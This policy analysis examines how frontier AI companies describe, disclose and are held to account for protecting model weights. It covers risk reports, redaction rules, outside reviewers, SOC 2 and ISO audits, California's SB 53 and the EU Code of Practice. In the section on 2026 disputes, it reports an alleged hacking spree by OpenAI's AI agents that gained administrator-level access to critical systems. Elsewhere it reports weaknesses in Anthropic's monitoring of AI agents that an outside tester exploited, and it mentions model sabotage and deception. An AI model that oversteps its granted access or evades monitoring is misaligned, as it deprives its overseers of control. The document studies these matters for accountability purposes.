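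OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards when it releases a model past the High threshold, but it may redact or summarize that information "where necessary". It does not promise to mark what it leaves out, so a reader who finds no mention of, say, backup copies of the weights can't tell whether OpenAI removed a passage about them or never wrote one.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) says that Google's security infrastructure is subject to penetration testing, but doesn't specify who runs the tests, how often, or whether the testers try to reach model weights. The description would be true if Google's own staff ran one test a year.

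Google DeepMind also assesses its own adherence to the framework at least once a year. Corporate governance bodies review the result, but the framework doesn't provide for an outside assessor or a published conclusion. Under its disclosure clause, Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities where appropriate, but only if a model has passed a critical threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The clause doesn't apply if the company judges its security adequate, so the evidence for that judgment stays inside the company.

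### How Anthropic's Risk Reports work

In version 3.4, Anthropic relies on Risk Reports rather than a separate clause on security audits. Each report must describe the protections in place, discuss how well they work, and cover noteworthy changes since the previous report. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, and each must describe the company as it stood no more than 30 days before publication.

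Anyone can check these deadlines. The rule on Risk Reports took effect with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and the first report is dated that month. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, the second came out on August 14, less than six months later. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it covered the company as of July 15, exactly 30 days before publication. Anthropic therefore met both deadlines, the 30-day one on the last possible day. The next report is due by the middle of February 2027.

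Anthropic may redact the public version for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, to keep the public safe, or for other reasons it doesn't list. It promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. Readers can't detect a redaction that Anthropic fails to acknowledge, but employees who receive the full text can, and there are at least 200 of them. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely.

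Those employees may be the best check on the reports' accuracy. An engineer who reads that every request for the weights needs a second approval, but knows of a system that doesn't require one, can report the discrepancy, anonymously if necessary. Anthropic promises to investigate what employees report, protect those who come forward, and update the board every quarter. If an employee's report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but it says only that it "may" tell the public.

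### When outsiders review a Risk Report

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if the redactions leave out so much that a reader can't meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions about risk. On a plain reading of the clause, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a version is significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review when the conditions aren't met, though that review may be private.

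The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not requested an outside review when the August report came out. The blogger thezvi thought it should at least do so next time. The Trust may not need to, because Anthropic reportedly told investors that it has met the threshold for automated research. If it has, the next Risk Report must go to an outside reviewer unless the public version is complete enough for readers to judge the risk themselves.

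Neither a reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal ties to anyone at the company. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Those comments must cover whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the company. The reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish any criticism.

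The process has limited value for weight security because Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in testing AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but not in judging whether a thief could get into a data centre. Anthropic can split a report among reviewers with different expertise, so it could give the security pages to a security firm, but it doesn't have to.

The review is also limited because the policy gives reviewers a document and "some time" for follow-up questions, but not access to logs or live systems. If the full text describes a two-person rule with three exceptions, a reviewer can judge whether those exceptions are dangerous, but would have to inspect the systems to find a fourth that Anthropic doesn't know about.

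In practice, Anthropic has sometimes shared more than the text. Its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) included a review by METR as a trial of a possible future process. Anthropic later said it would ask reviewers of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 to comment on its redactions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February Risk Report, Anthropic supplied a private document with an internal review, monitoring results and details of a staff survey. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. That review dealt with automated research, but Anthropic could share test results and access records for the weights in the same way.

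### What Anthropic has published about its weights

Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 has about eight pages on security. Anthropic matches each criterion of the standard to the measures it thinks satisfy it, so readers can follow its argument. It says outsiders audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it, but it doesn't name the auditors, date their work, or reveal what they suggested. A design audit also can't show whether the finished controls work.

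Readers of that report can confirm little beyond which measures Anthropic said it had. The report covers only a selection of the controls, so most of what Anthropic left out is not marked as redacted.

An appendix of about two pages in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten notable controls. Some of the descriptions are firmer than those of 2025. For example, "only pre-approved software can execute on employee devices" would be disproved by a single unapproved program running on one of those devices. The appendix also restates the aims of ASL-3 and the attackers outside its scope, both of which Anthropic had dropped from the policy itself. This gives an inspector a better idea of what "ASL-3 protections" means in 2026, although Anthropic now writes that the safeguards "aim to be" highly protective.

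Anthropic redacted part of a note on two-person approval and the whole appendix just before the one on weights, citing public safety for both. It also redacted that appendix's title, so readers can't tell whether the appendix concerns weights.

According to the summary from rud.is, the August report lists the same ten controls. This is some evidence that Anthropic maintained its protections in those months. But the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so any particular control probably has a redacted caveat. If every set of six is equally likely, the chance that neither two-person approval nor the limits on outgoing data has one is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13 percent. February's redacted note makes it even more likely that two-person approval is among the six.

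The caveats could be trivial, such as a control that doesn't apply to a retired system, or they could allow an easy route to the weights. An external reviewer with the full text could tell the public whether they matter without revealing them. It is also unclear whether protection got worse between February and August or Anthropic became more thorough in recording its exceptions.

In August, Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet defend against the sophisticated insiders and state attackers that ASL-3 does not cover. An outsider would need access to all the other developers to confirm the claim about them. Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, because its models run on more computers at providers whose security varies, attackers are improving faster than defences, and better safeguards on legitimate access make a stolen copy more attractive.

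The report also covers incidents. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic reported that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed the weights. Readers cannot check this account, but without the report they would not have known about the incident.

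A longer failure shows why a written description is weak evidence that a control works. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block dangerous biology content to traffic from the companies that supply human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. When Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

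These classifiers don't protect weights, but they were off for this whole group when Anthropic published its February Risk Report, which listed them among its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic apparently did not know. A rule on access to weights could fail unnoticed in the same way if one system bypassed both the rule and the log. A reviewer who read only the report could not detect the failure, but an auditor who tested the control on every system might. Anthropic's reporting rules require it to describe such deviations, and its disclosure of this one counts in their favour.

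### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer

OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that internal and external assessments validate its security controls. It mentions red teaming (staged attacks), penetration testing, scans for known flaws, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. A reader can check with the issuing body whether a certificate is valid, but the framework doesn't name the auditors or give dates, findings or repairs. It contains much less information than the public summary OpenAI describes in its Preparedness Framework.

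OpenAI's system card for Astra mentions encryption and access controls but gives no results from tests of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these protections operated throughout the summer of 2026, or whether an auditor examined the systems on which OpenAI trained Astra.

Google DeepMind's framework describes a general, company-wide approach to AI security with six elements, including "strong security foundations" and automated defences. Google does not state which security level protects any particular model. The framework explains what Google DeepMind thinks the field should do about a model that can help with cyberattacks, but does not say what Google has done about its own.

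### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 show about theft

A SOC 2 type 2 report is useful evidence about whether routine controls worked, such as removing access when employees leave. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an outside body found the company to have a working system for assessing its security risks and for choosing and reviewing controls. Neither shows that a capable thief would fail to take the weights, and neither assessment has to include a serious attempt to steal them. Both apply only to the systems in their stated scope, which might include the service that customers use but not the machines on which researchers train new models. ISO 27001 also lets a company decide how much risk to accept, and SOC 2 relies on the company's own objectives, so two certified companies can protect their weights very differently.

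Anthropic's old policy gave SOC 2 compliance as an example of outside validation under ASL-2, the lower standard, which was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. For ASL-3, it listed SOC 2 among the guidance to follow but also expected independent tests by expert attackers, which suggests that SOC 2 compliance alone was not enough. When Anthropic or OpenAI cites a SOC 2 report as evidence about weights, readers need to know whether the report covers the systems that store them. Companies usually share the full reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, so the public can't look this up.

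### What secrecy protects

The companies have a strong case for withholding details of weaknesses they haven't fixed. Someone planning a theft has to spend time finding out which systems hold the weights, which controls protect them, and where those controls don't apply. Publishing Anthropic's six caveats might save a criminal group months of searching and help groups that could never have found the gaps themselves. A company can also take a long time to close a gap in a system it can't switch off.

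Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents from the August report, partly to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. A model that knew these weaknesses might be better at evading the monitoring. But an outside researcher from METR was able to spend three weeks attacking the monitoring in February and March, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

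The main reply to the secrecy argument is that the company can give the details to a reviewer who is bound to keep them confidential, and the public can get the reviewer's conclusion. Readers don't need to know which control has an exception if a competent and independent reviewer tells them that none of the exceptions would let one employee copy the weights alone.

Outside review also creates risks. Any reviewer who holds a list of weaknesses becomes a target for thieves, and a small research organisation may have weaker security than the company it reviews. Anthropic takes this risk seriously enough to restrict the full Risk Report even among its own staff. A company can reduce the danger by having reviewers work on its premises and take no files away. Reviewers may also soften their criticism to be invited back. To prevent this, Anthropic's rules exclude teams whose revenue and reputation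 depend entirely on companies like itself, but few organisations have the necessary skills without that dependence.

Secrecy also justifies much less silence than the companies keep. The exact limit on outgoing data could help a thief, but the name of an audit firm and the month of its visit would hardly do so. A company could publish the following without describing a single weakness:

- who tested the protection of the weights, and when;
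- whether the test covered every place that stores them, including partners' data centres;
- which class of attacker the testers imitated;
- how many serious problems they found, and how many the company had fixed after 90 days.

The last item might reveal that gaps remain, so a company could reasonably delay publishing that number until it had closed them. A thief would learn almost nothing useful from the other three, but readers could use them to distinguish a month-long attempt to steal the weights from an afternoon spent scanning a website.

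## How California and European law bear on the wording

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks little more than embarrassment. California added a legal risk on January 1, 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union asks for more detail about security, but most of that detail goes to a regulator rather than the public.

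### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

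The company therefore has to address insiders as well as outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of protection, lists no controls and doesn't mention RAND's scale. A company could comply with this part of the law by accurately describing very weak security and then providing it.

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", so, as with OpenAI's governance framework, it's unclear whether the word covers models already on sale. The law elsewhere uses "release date" for a model's launch, which suggests that "unreleased" excludes those models. But the law also requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which favours including them.

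A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. One such penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

The same penalty applies if a large developer makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it follows its framework or how it manages catastrophic risk. The law excuses a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for instance, listed classifiers among the company's protections while they were switched off for a large group of contractors. If Anthropic didn't know this, the excuse would depend on whether it was reasonable not to have checked.

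Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore recover a redacted passage, but not details that the company never wrote down.

California's SB 53 does little to expose thefts of model weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that discovers a theft therefore has no duty under the law to report it if nobody has yet been hurt.

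California lawmakers also considered requiring yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a State Assembly analysis. The enacted law requires a company only to describe its approach to using third parties.

### Why a vague clause is harder to breach

Suppose two companies each let a single engineer export model weights without a second approval on 12 occasions. The first company's framework requires two people to approve every export. The Attorney General could prove the breach from the company's logs. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, but if a court treated each export as a separate violation, the penalty could reach $12 million. The second company's framework says that weights are "appropriately protected". The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that protection with these lapses was not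 appropriate, and the company could call its own experts to testify that it was.

The two companies behaved the same way, but the one that made the clearer promise faces much greater legal risk. SB 53 therefore gives companies a financial reason to write less, or to replace "will" with "may".

Vague clauses can still be enforced. Courts often decide whether somebody took reasonable care, and they can use industry practice as a guide. A judge has to reach a decision even where two competent inspectors would disagree. But that decision comes after a long dispute about one company's conduct, and until then neither the company nor the public can be sure what the clause required.

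An empty clause also carries some risk. A company must publish a description of its practices, and "weights are appropriately protected" barely describes one, so the Attorney General could argue that the document doesn't comply with the law. It is uncertain how successful this argument would be. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed how much detail frameworks should contain among the choices California faces in applying the law.

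Clear wording helps employees too. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe their company has violated the law and report it to the Attorney General. An employee who finds an export with only one approval can point to the two-person clause. Under the vague clause, they would have to argue with people who know the system better about whether the safeguards were adequate.

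### Which of a company's documents the law covers

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy and a separate document for legal compliance. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI designates that document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers how the company protects model weights, assesses risks and responds to incidents. Anthropic published it on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

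The split limits the legal force that SB 53 gives to promises in the voluntary policies. If Anthropic weakened its "ASL-3 protections", it might break the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law, unless its compliance framework made the same promise. Similarly, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says employees "must authenticate" with a second proof of identity, but its governance framework mentions multi-factor authentication only as an example of an access control. The ban on misleading statements could still apply to what a company says about its voluntary policy.

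SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its governance framework, so the framework's descriptions of security controls work much like promises. They are written in the present tense, which would not normally commit OpenAI to keeping the controls. Because the framework says that weights have encryption "at rest and in transit", an unencrypted copy on a forgotten server would be evidence of noncompliance. OpenAI can still change the text, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

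The governance framework also assigns the duty to specific companies, which corporate policies often don't do. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States and another, in Ireland, responsible for the European Code.

OpenAI's document is less clear about scope. OpenAI writes that its "risk assessment and mitigation processes" apply to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. If that limit also applied to the security section, the section might not cover the weights of a model still in training. The limit probably applies only to the section on risk assessment, since a document that didn't cover those weights would leave out much of what California asks about.

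### The European Code's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires companies to give their most advanced general-purpose models adequate cybersecurity protection. "Adequate" is as hard to check in a statute as in a company policy, so the EU has a *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that fills in some of the detail. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025.

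A company that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its protections should stop. They must include insiders, outsiders not working for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Google DeepMind's Security level 2+ adds measures against much the same groups. The Code doesn't require protection against a foreign intelligence service unless the company expects one to attack, and it doesn't specify how often the protections should succeed.

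The company then has to put in place "appropriate" protections that meet its goal, including those on the Code's own list, though it may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Inspectors could disagree about whether a substitute was good enough, but they could compare it with a named measure, which SB 53 does not provide.

The Code is clearer than SB 53 about how long protection must last. Under the Code, a company must protect a model's weights until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them, so launching the model for paying customers doesn't end the duty. Because OpenAI wrote its governance framework for both laws, the Code's rule supports reading "unreleased model weights" in the framework as all weights that OpenAI has not published.

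The Code has one exemption, for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This comparison is easier to check than the one Google DeepMind and OpenAI use, because anyone can test a downloadable model. Those companies can relax their protections because of a closed rival's weak security, which outsiders can't observe. The meaning of "inferior" is somewhat unclear, since a model might be worse than the public one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens.

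### OpenAI's headings and the Code's list

OpenAI groups the security measures in its governance framework under four headings: protection of unreleased weights, hardened access through software interfaces, insider threats, and security assurance. These match four of the Code's headings almost word for word, but the measures under them match less closely. The table compares OpenAI's text with the measures for unreleased models that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, picks out from the Code.

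| Measure in the Code | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|
| A secure internal register of every device and place that stores weights | Not mentioned |
| No unauthorised copying to devices the company doesn't manage | Access controls, monitoring and "detailed logging"; no mention of unmanaged devices |
| No unauthorised access in transit, at rest or in temporary storage | Encryption "at rest and in transit"; temporary storage not mentioned |
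| Physical access only for staff who need it, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices | "Access controls and inspections" |

The register would be the most useful of these to an inspector. To check whether all copies of the weights are encrypted, an inspector first has to find them, and a register gives a list to compare with a search of the company's systems. OpenAI may well keep one, because it describes its list of security measures as non-exhaustive.

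The gaps may also exist because the governance framework has a second purpose. It serves as OpenAI's complete framework for California, but for the EU it is only a public summary of a fuller text, which the Code requires companies to give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The fuller text should name the outside attackers that OpenAI aims to stop, which the public one doesn't. A European official could therefore check OpenAI's security against a more precise promise than a Californian prosecutor could.

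This arrangement removes some of the incentive to be vague, because a company can give the regulator details without revealing them to thieves. Outsiders benefit only if the regulator acts on what it reads. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce these rules from August 2, 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could therefore be fined €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's $1 million per violation.

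### What happened to SL3

The Code could have been more specific. METR publishes template frameworks for developers, and their successive versions show how the expected wording changed during 2025. The April version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, drew mainly on the Code's third draft. It required security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", with stronger security for riskier models. It specified SL4 or higher for a model that could automate much of AI research.

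In August, METR revised the text to follow the final Code. The summary no longer set a general minimum of SL3 and instead called for security that was "robust" and "designed to protect against threat actors". SL3 remained in the sections on cyberattacks and on weapons, and the minimum for AI research fell from SL4 to SL3. METR noted that the Code does not prescribe any of these levels. A company can still promise SL3 under the Code, or it can choose a goal that is harder to test.

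Even METR's more specific wording is ambiguous. It refers to RAND's SL3 "security goal" for cyberattacks but to SL3 "standards" for weapons, and "standards" could mean either that goal or RAND's list of measures.

METR's summary also shows how a paraphrase can change an exemption. It applies the security requirement to models "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". For example, if two open-weight models score 60 and 80 on a test and a company's closed model scores 70, the Code exempts the closed model because it is inferior to the better open-weight model. Read literally, METR's sentence could apply the requirement to that closed model, because it is not inferior to the weaker one.

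By November, METR had added California's requirements and a key showing which passages came from which law. It warned that it did not believe the text was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore copy wording that closely follows both laws and still have security that METR considers too weak.

### Two disputes in 2026

The year's two main disputes about OpenAI's safety commitments show how wording affects enforcement, though neither was about stolen weights. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to keep its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that the rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI denied violating the law.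 It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

OpenAI could thus defend itself by citing the ambiguity of its own text. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. A similar claim would also be harder to make today, because the broken promise would have to appear in both the governance framework and the Preparedness Framework.

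In the second dispute, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and over similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and secure test environments and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, the kind of access a weight thief would want. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment but includes no reply.

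The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A claim that public assurances were misleading doesn't require proof that the company broke a clause of its framework, so it can be brought even when the framework is vaguely worded. If a company tells customers that its security is "robust" while knowing of serious gaps, the statement may mislead them even though no inspector could define "robust".

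Evidence is still hard to get. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI has answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the office has so far seen less of OpenAI's systems than a security auditor would need to check whether two people approved an export.

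## What outside graders found when they scored the frameworks

Several research groups have scored the companies' safety frameworks, and other commentators have analyzed the wording in detail. These graders worked mostly from what the companies had published, and none inspected the systems that hold the weights. Their results are therefore better evidence of how precise the commitments are than of how well the weights are protected.

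### How the graders worked

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, GovAI researchers Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed an early scheme for grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, such as whether outsiders can understand what the commitments entail and how likely the company is to comply with them. They gave only sample grades and did not grade real companies. They suggested that outside researchers could apply the rubric through a survey, perhaps with a workshop to discuss and revise their grades, or that an auditor could apply it with access to confidential information. They also warned that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, so different graders might give inconsistent scores. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 would have to reject such criteria.

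Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two more reviewed every score. The graders gave lower marks for discretionary wording such as "we may consider", and published a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so a company can dispute a particular mark.

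The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used evidence sheets from the institute and graded the areas they knew best. Safety frameworks are one of the six areas. The institute took its four indicators for that area from SaferAI, so its grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's. The experts could decide how much each indicator counted, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the wording on protecting model weights affected the results.

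The table also includes the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Grading of the frameworks | Versions graded | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Anthropic 2.2, Google DeepMind 3.0, OpenAI 2 | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Texts from before 2026 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Anthropic 3.2, Google DeepMind 3.1, OpenAI 2 | B- | C | C+ |

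The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the SaferAI scores is too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving three of them by 25 points each would change a company's total by about 1.2 points, which is enough to close the gap. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent.

Most of these scores are also out of date. The SaferAI paper and the 2025 index came before Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's Security level 2+, so only their OpenAI scores still apply to a text that appears to be in force. SaferAI also publishes ratings online, which it updated in July 2026. The newer index used evidence up to June 3 but lists version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had updated the policy on May 26. This matters little for weight security, because Anthropic has logged no change to that part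 of the policy since version 3.0.

### What the scores show about weight security

Stelling and colleagues scored two aspects of weight security separately, and the companies did well on different ones. The first is how secure a framework requires the weights to be at each capability threshold, and the second is how well it describes the measures for reaching that level of security. This is close to the difference between promising an outcome and promising a measure.

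Google DeepMind scored 75 percent on the required level of security because it cites RAND's levels and gives reasons for each. OpenAI scored 10 percent, the lowest of the twelve, because it does not state what level would be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 40 percent on their security measures. Amazon scored highest on measures, at 74 percent, because it describes its security over nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards.

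Anthropic's score of 40 percent is weak evidence of how well it protects its most dangerous models. Stelling and colleagues found that its policy gives detailed measures for the lower ASL-2 standard but only broad outcomes for ASL-3. They graded only the frameworks, so they did not count Anthropic's separate report on its ASL-3 controls.

A high score does not make a clause checkable, either. The highest mark for stating a required level, 90 percent, went to G42, a company whose framework says it should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation could obtain the weights. The framework makes clear that this includes criminals, terrorists and attackers sponsored by a state, which is more than OpenAI does. But two inspectors could examine the same systems and disagree about whether a theft was highly unlikely. They would probably agree about whether Amazon had used the encryption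 standard it names. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.)

Google DeepMind's 75 percent has a similar limit, because the company earned it by stating its security levels clearly and explaining them, not by setting them high. The version that Stelling and colleagues graded still recommended plain SL2 for models that could be misused.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 25 percent on showing that their security measures are good enough for the level of security they need. Amazon scored 50 percent, partly because it uses formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves) to verify some of its controls. Anthropic and OpenAI also scored 25 percent on having outsiders verify that the measures are sufficient, and Stelling and colleagues found no other company with a substantial process for this.

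The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights. It says it cannot assess what they invest in this protection because they rarely disclose it. Its panel praised the text of Google DeepMind's framework for making sound use of RAND's levels. Anthropic's B- therefore does not show that its weights are safer than Google's.

The AI Lab Watch commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges OpenAI's security appendix more harshly than SaferAI's 40 percent might suggest. Its author found it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these", referring to items such as giving each person only the access they need. The author wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it plans to withstand, share its record of security incidents, and publish results such as a competent team's failure to carry out a particular attack. The two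 assessments are compatible. SaferAI scored the measures OpenAI describes, and there are a fair number of them, but such a list does not show how hard the weights would be to steal.

### Where the graders agree and disagree

The graders agree most about Google DeepMind's governance, meaning who makes decisions and who can challenge them. Stelling and colleagues gave it 12 percent, compared with 49 percent for Anthropic and 35 percent for OpenAI. They traced part of the problem to version 3.0 of the framework, which replaced the three internal councils named in version 2.0 with an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute still found it unclear in the newer version which body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, and the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes much the same complaint.

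The graders disagree about the value of OpenAI's committees. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group and 90 percent for oversight by a board committee. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) looked at the same bodies in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* and concluded that the framework does not guarantee any protective measure.

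Coggins and colleagues used affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do. They sorted passages of the framework by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. Unlike a request, a demand leaves no way to avoid the action. They found that the framework requests safety measures but never demands them, because the chief executive can overrule or bypass the advisory group and the board is not required to step in.

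Coggins and colleagues make a strong argument about the chief executive, and it applies to weight security too. The Future of Life Institute has also recommended removing the leadership's power to override the group. Coggins and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. They say the framework cannot require anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every company's policy, so it does not show that OpenAI's is weaker than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. They also doubt the board committee's independence because the chief executive helped to lead it, but they rely on a 2024 announcement, and the committee's membership may have changed by the time they wrote.

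The two assessments differ mainly because the groups were looking for different things. SaferAI gives credit for having an advisory body and describing its role, while Coggins and colleagues ask whether anyone could bypass that body, so a company can do well on the first assessment and badly on the second.

Readers also disagreed about Anthropic's rewrite. In the 2026 index, one panellist wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet its grade rose by one step. The panel considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and gave it credit for its risk officer and outside reviews. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Williams and Freund, who came to support the rewrite, still thought Anthropic could have firmly promised more, such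 as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute later reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. But OpenAI's text dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so OpenAI's case, at least, does not confirm the fear.

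Google DeepMind's grade, by contrast, fell by one step between the two indexes, although the company had meanwhile raised its recommended security for models open to misuse. The newsletter article called version 3.1 a meaningful improvement and praised Security level 2+ in particular. The panel graded the whole framework and gained a member between editions, so the lower grade is not evidence that its members thought the security wording had become worse. OpenAI's unchanged text received the same grade both times, which is a small sign that the grading was consistent.

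The newsletter article's subtitle also presents a recommendation as a promise. It says that Google DeepMind "commits to a higher security standard", but the framework calls its security levels "recommended". Someone who read only the subtitle would expect to be able to hold the company to level 2+.

### Whether grading rewards prose over security

One objection to the gradings is that a company can raise its score by writing more, without making its weights harder to steal. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this. They assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could get credit for promising an outside audit and then choose an incompetent auditor. They also warn that scores may be too low for a company with strong security and a short framework, and too high for one that ignores its own detailed framework.

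OpenAI's first framework, for example, promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the company's evaluations of its models. According to the AI Lab Watch commentary, OpenAI ignored that promise, and its second framework provides for outside evaluation only if the company thinks a deployment warrants it. The commentary calls the new wording weaker but more honest. Someone grading the texts alone would score the first version higher on this point, even though OpenAI did not carry out the audits.

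The objection also affects comparisons between companies. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company with the best-scoring passage on every criterion would get 54 percent, three times the median of 18, and they infer that companies could do much better by copying each other. But some of the best passages come from companies that do not build the most capable models, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. Ambitious promises may therefore be easier for them to make. Amazon's 74 percent shows that a company can publish detailed security measures, but not how burdensome the same measures would be for OpenAI or Anthropic.

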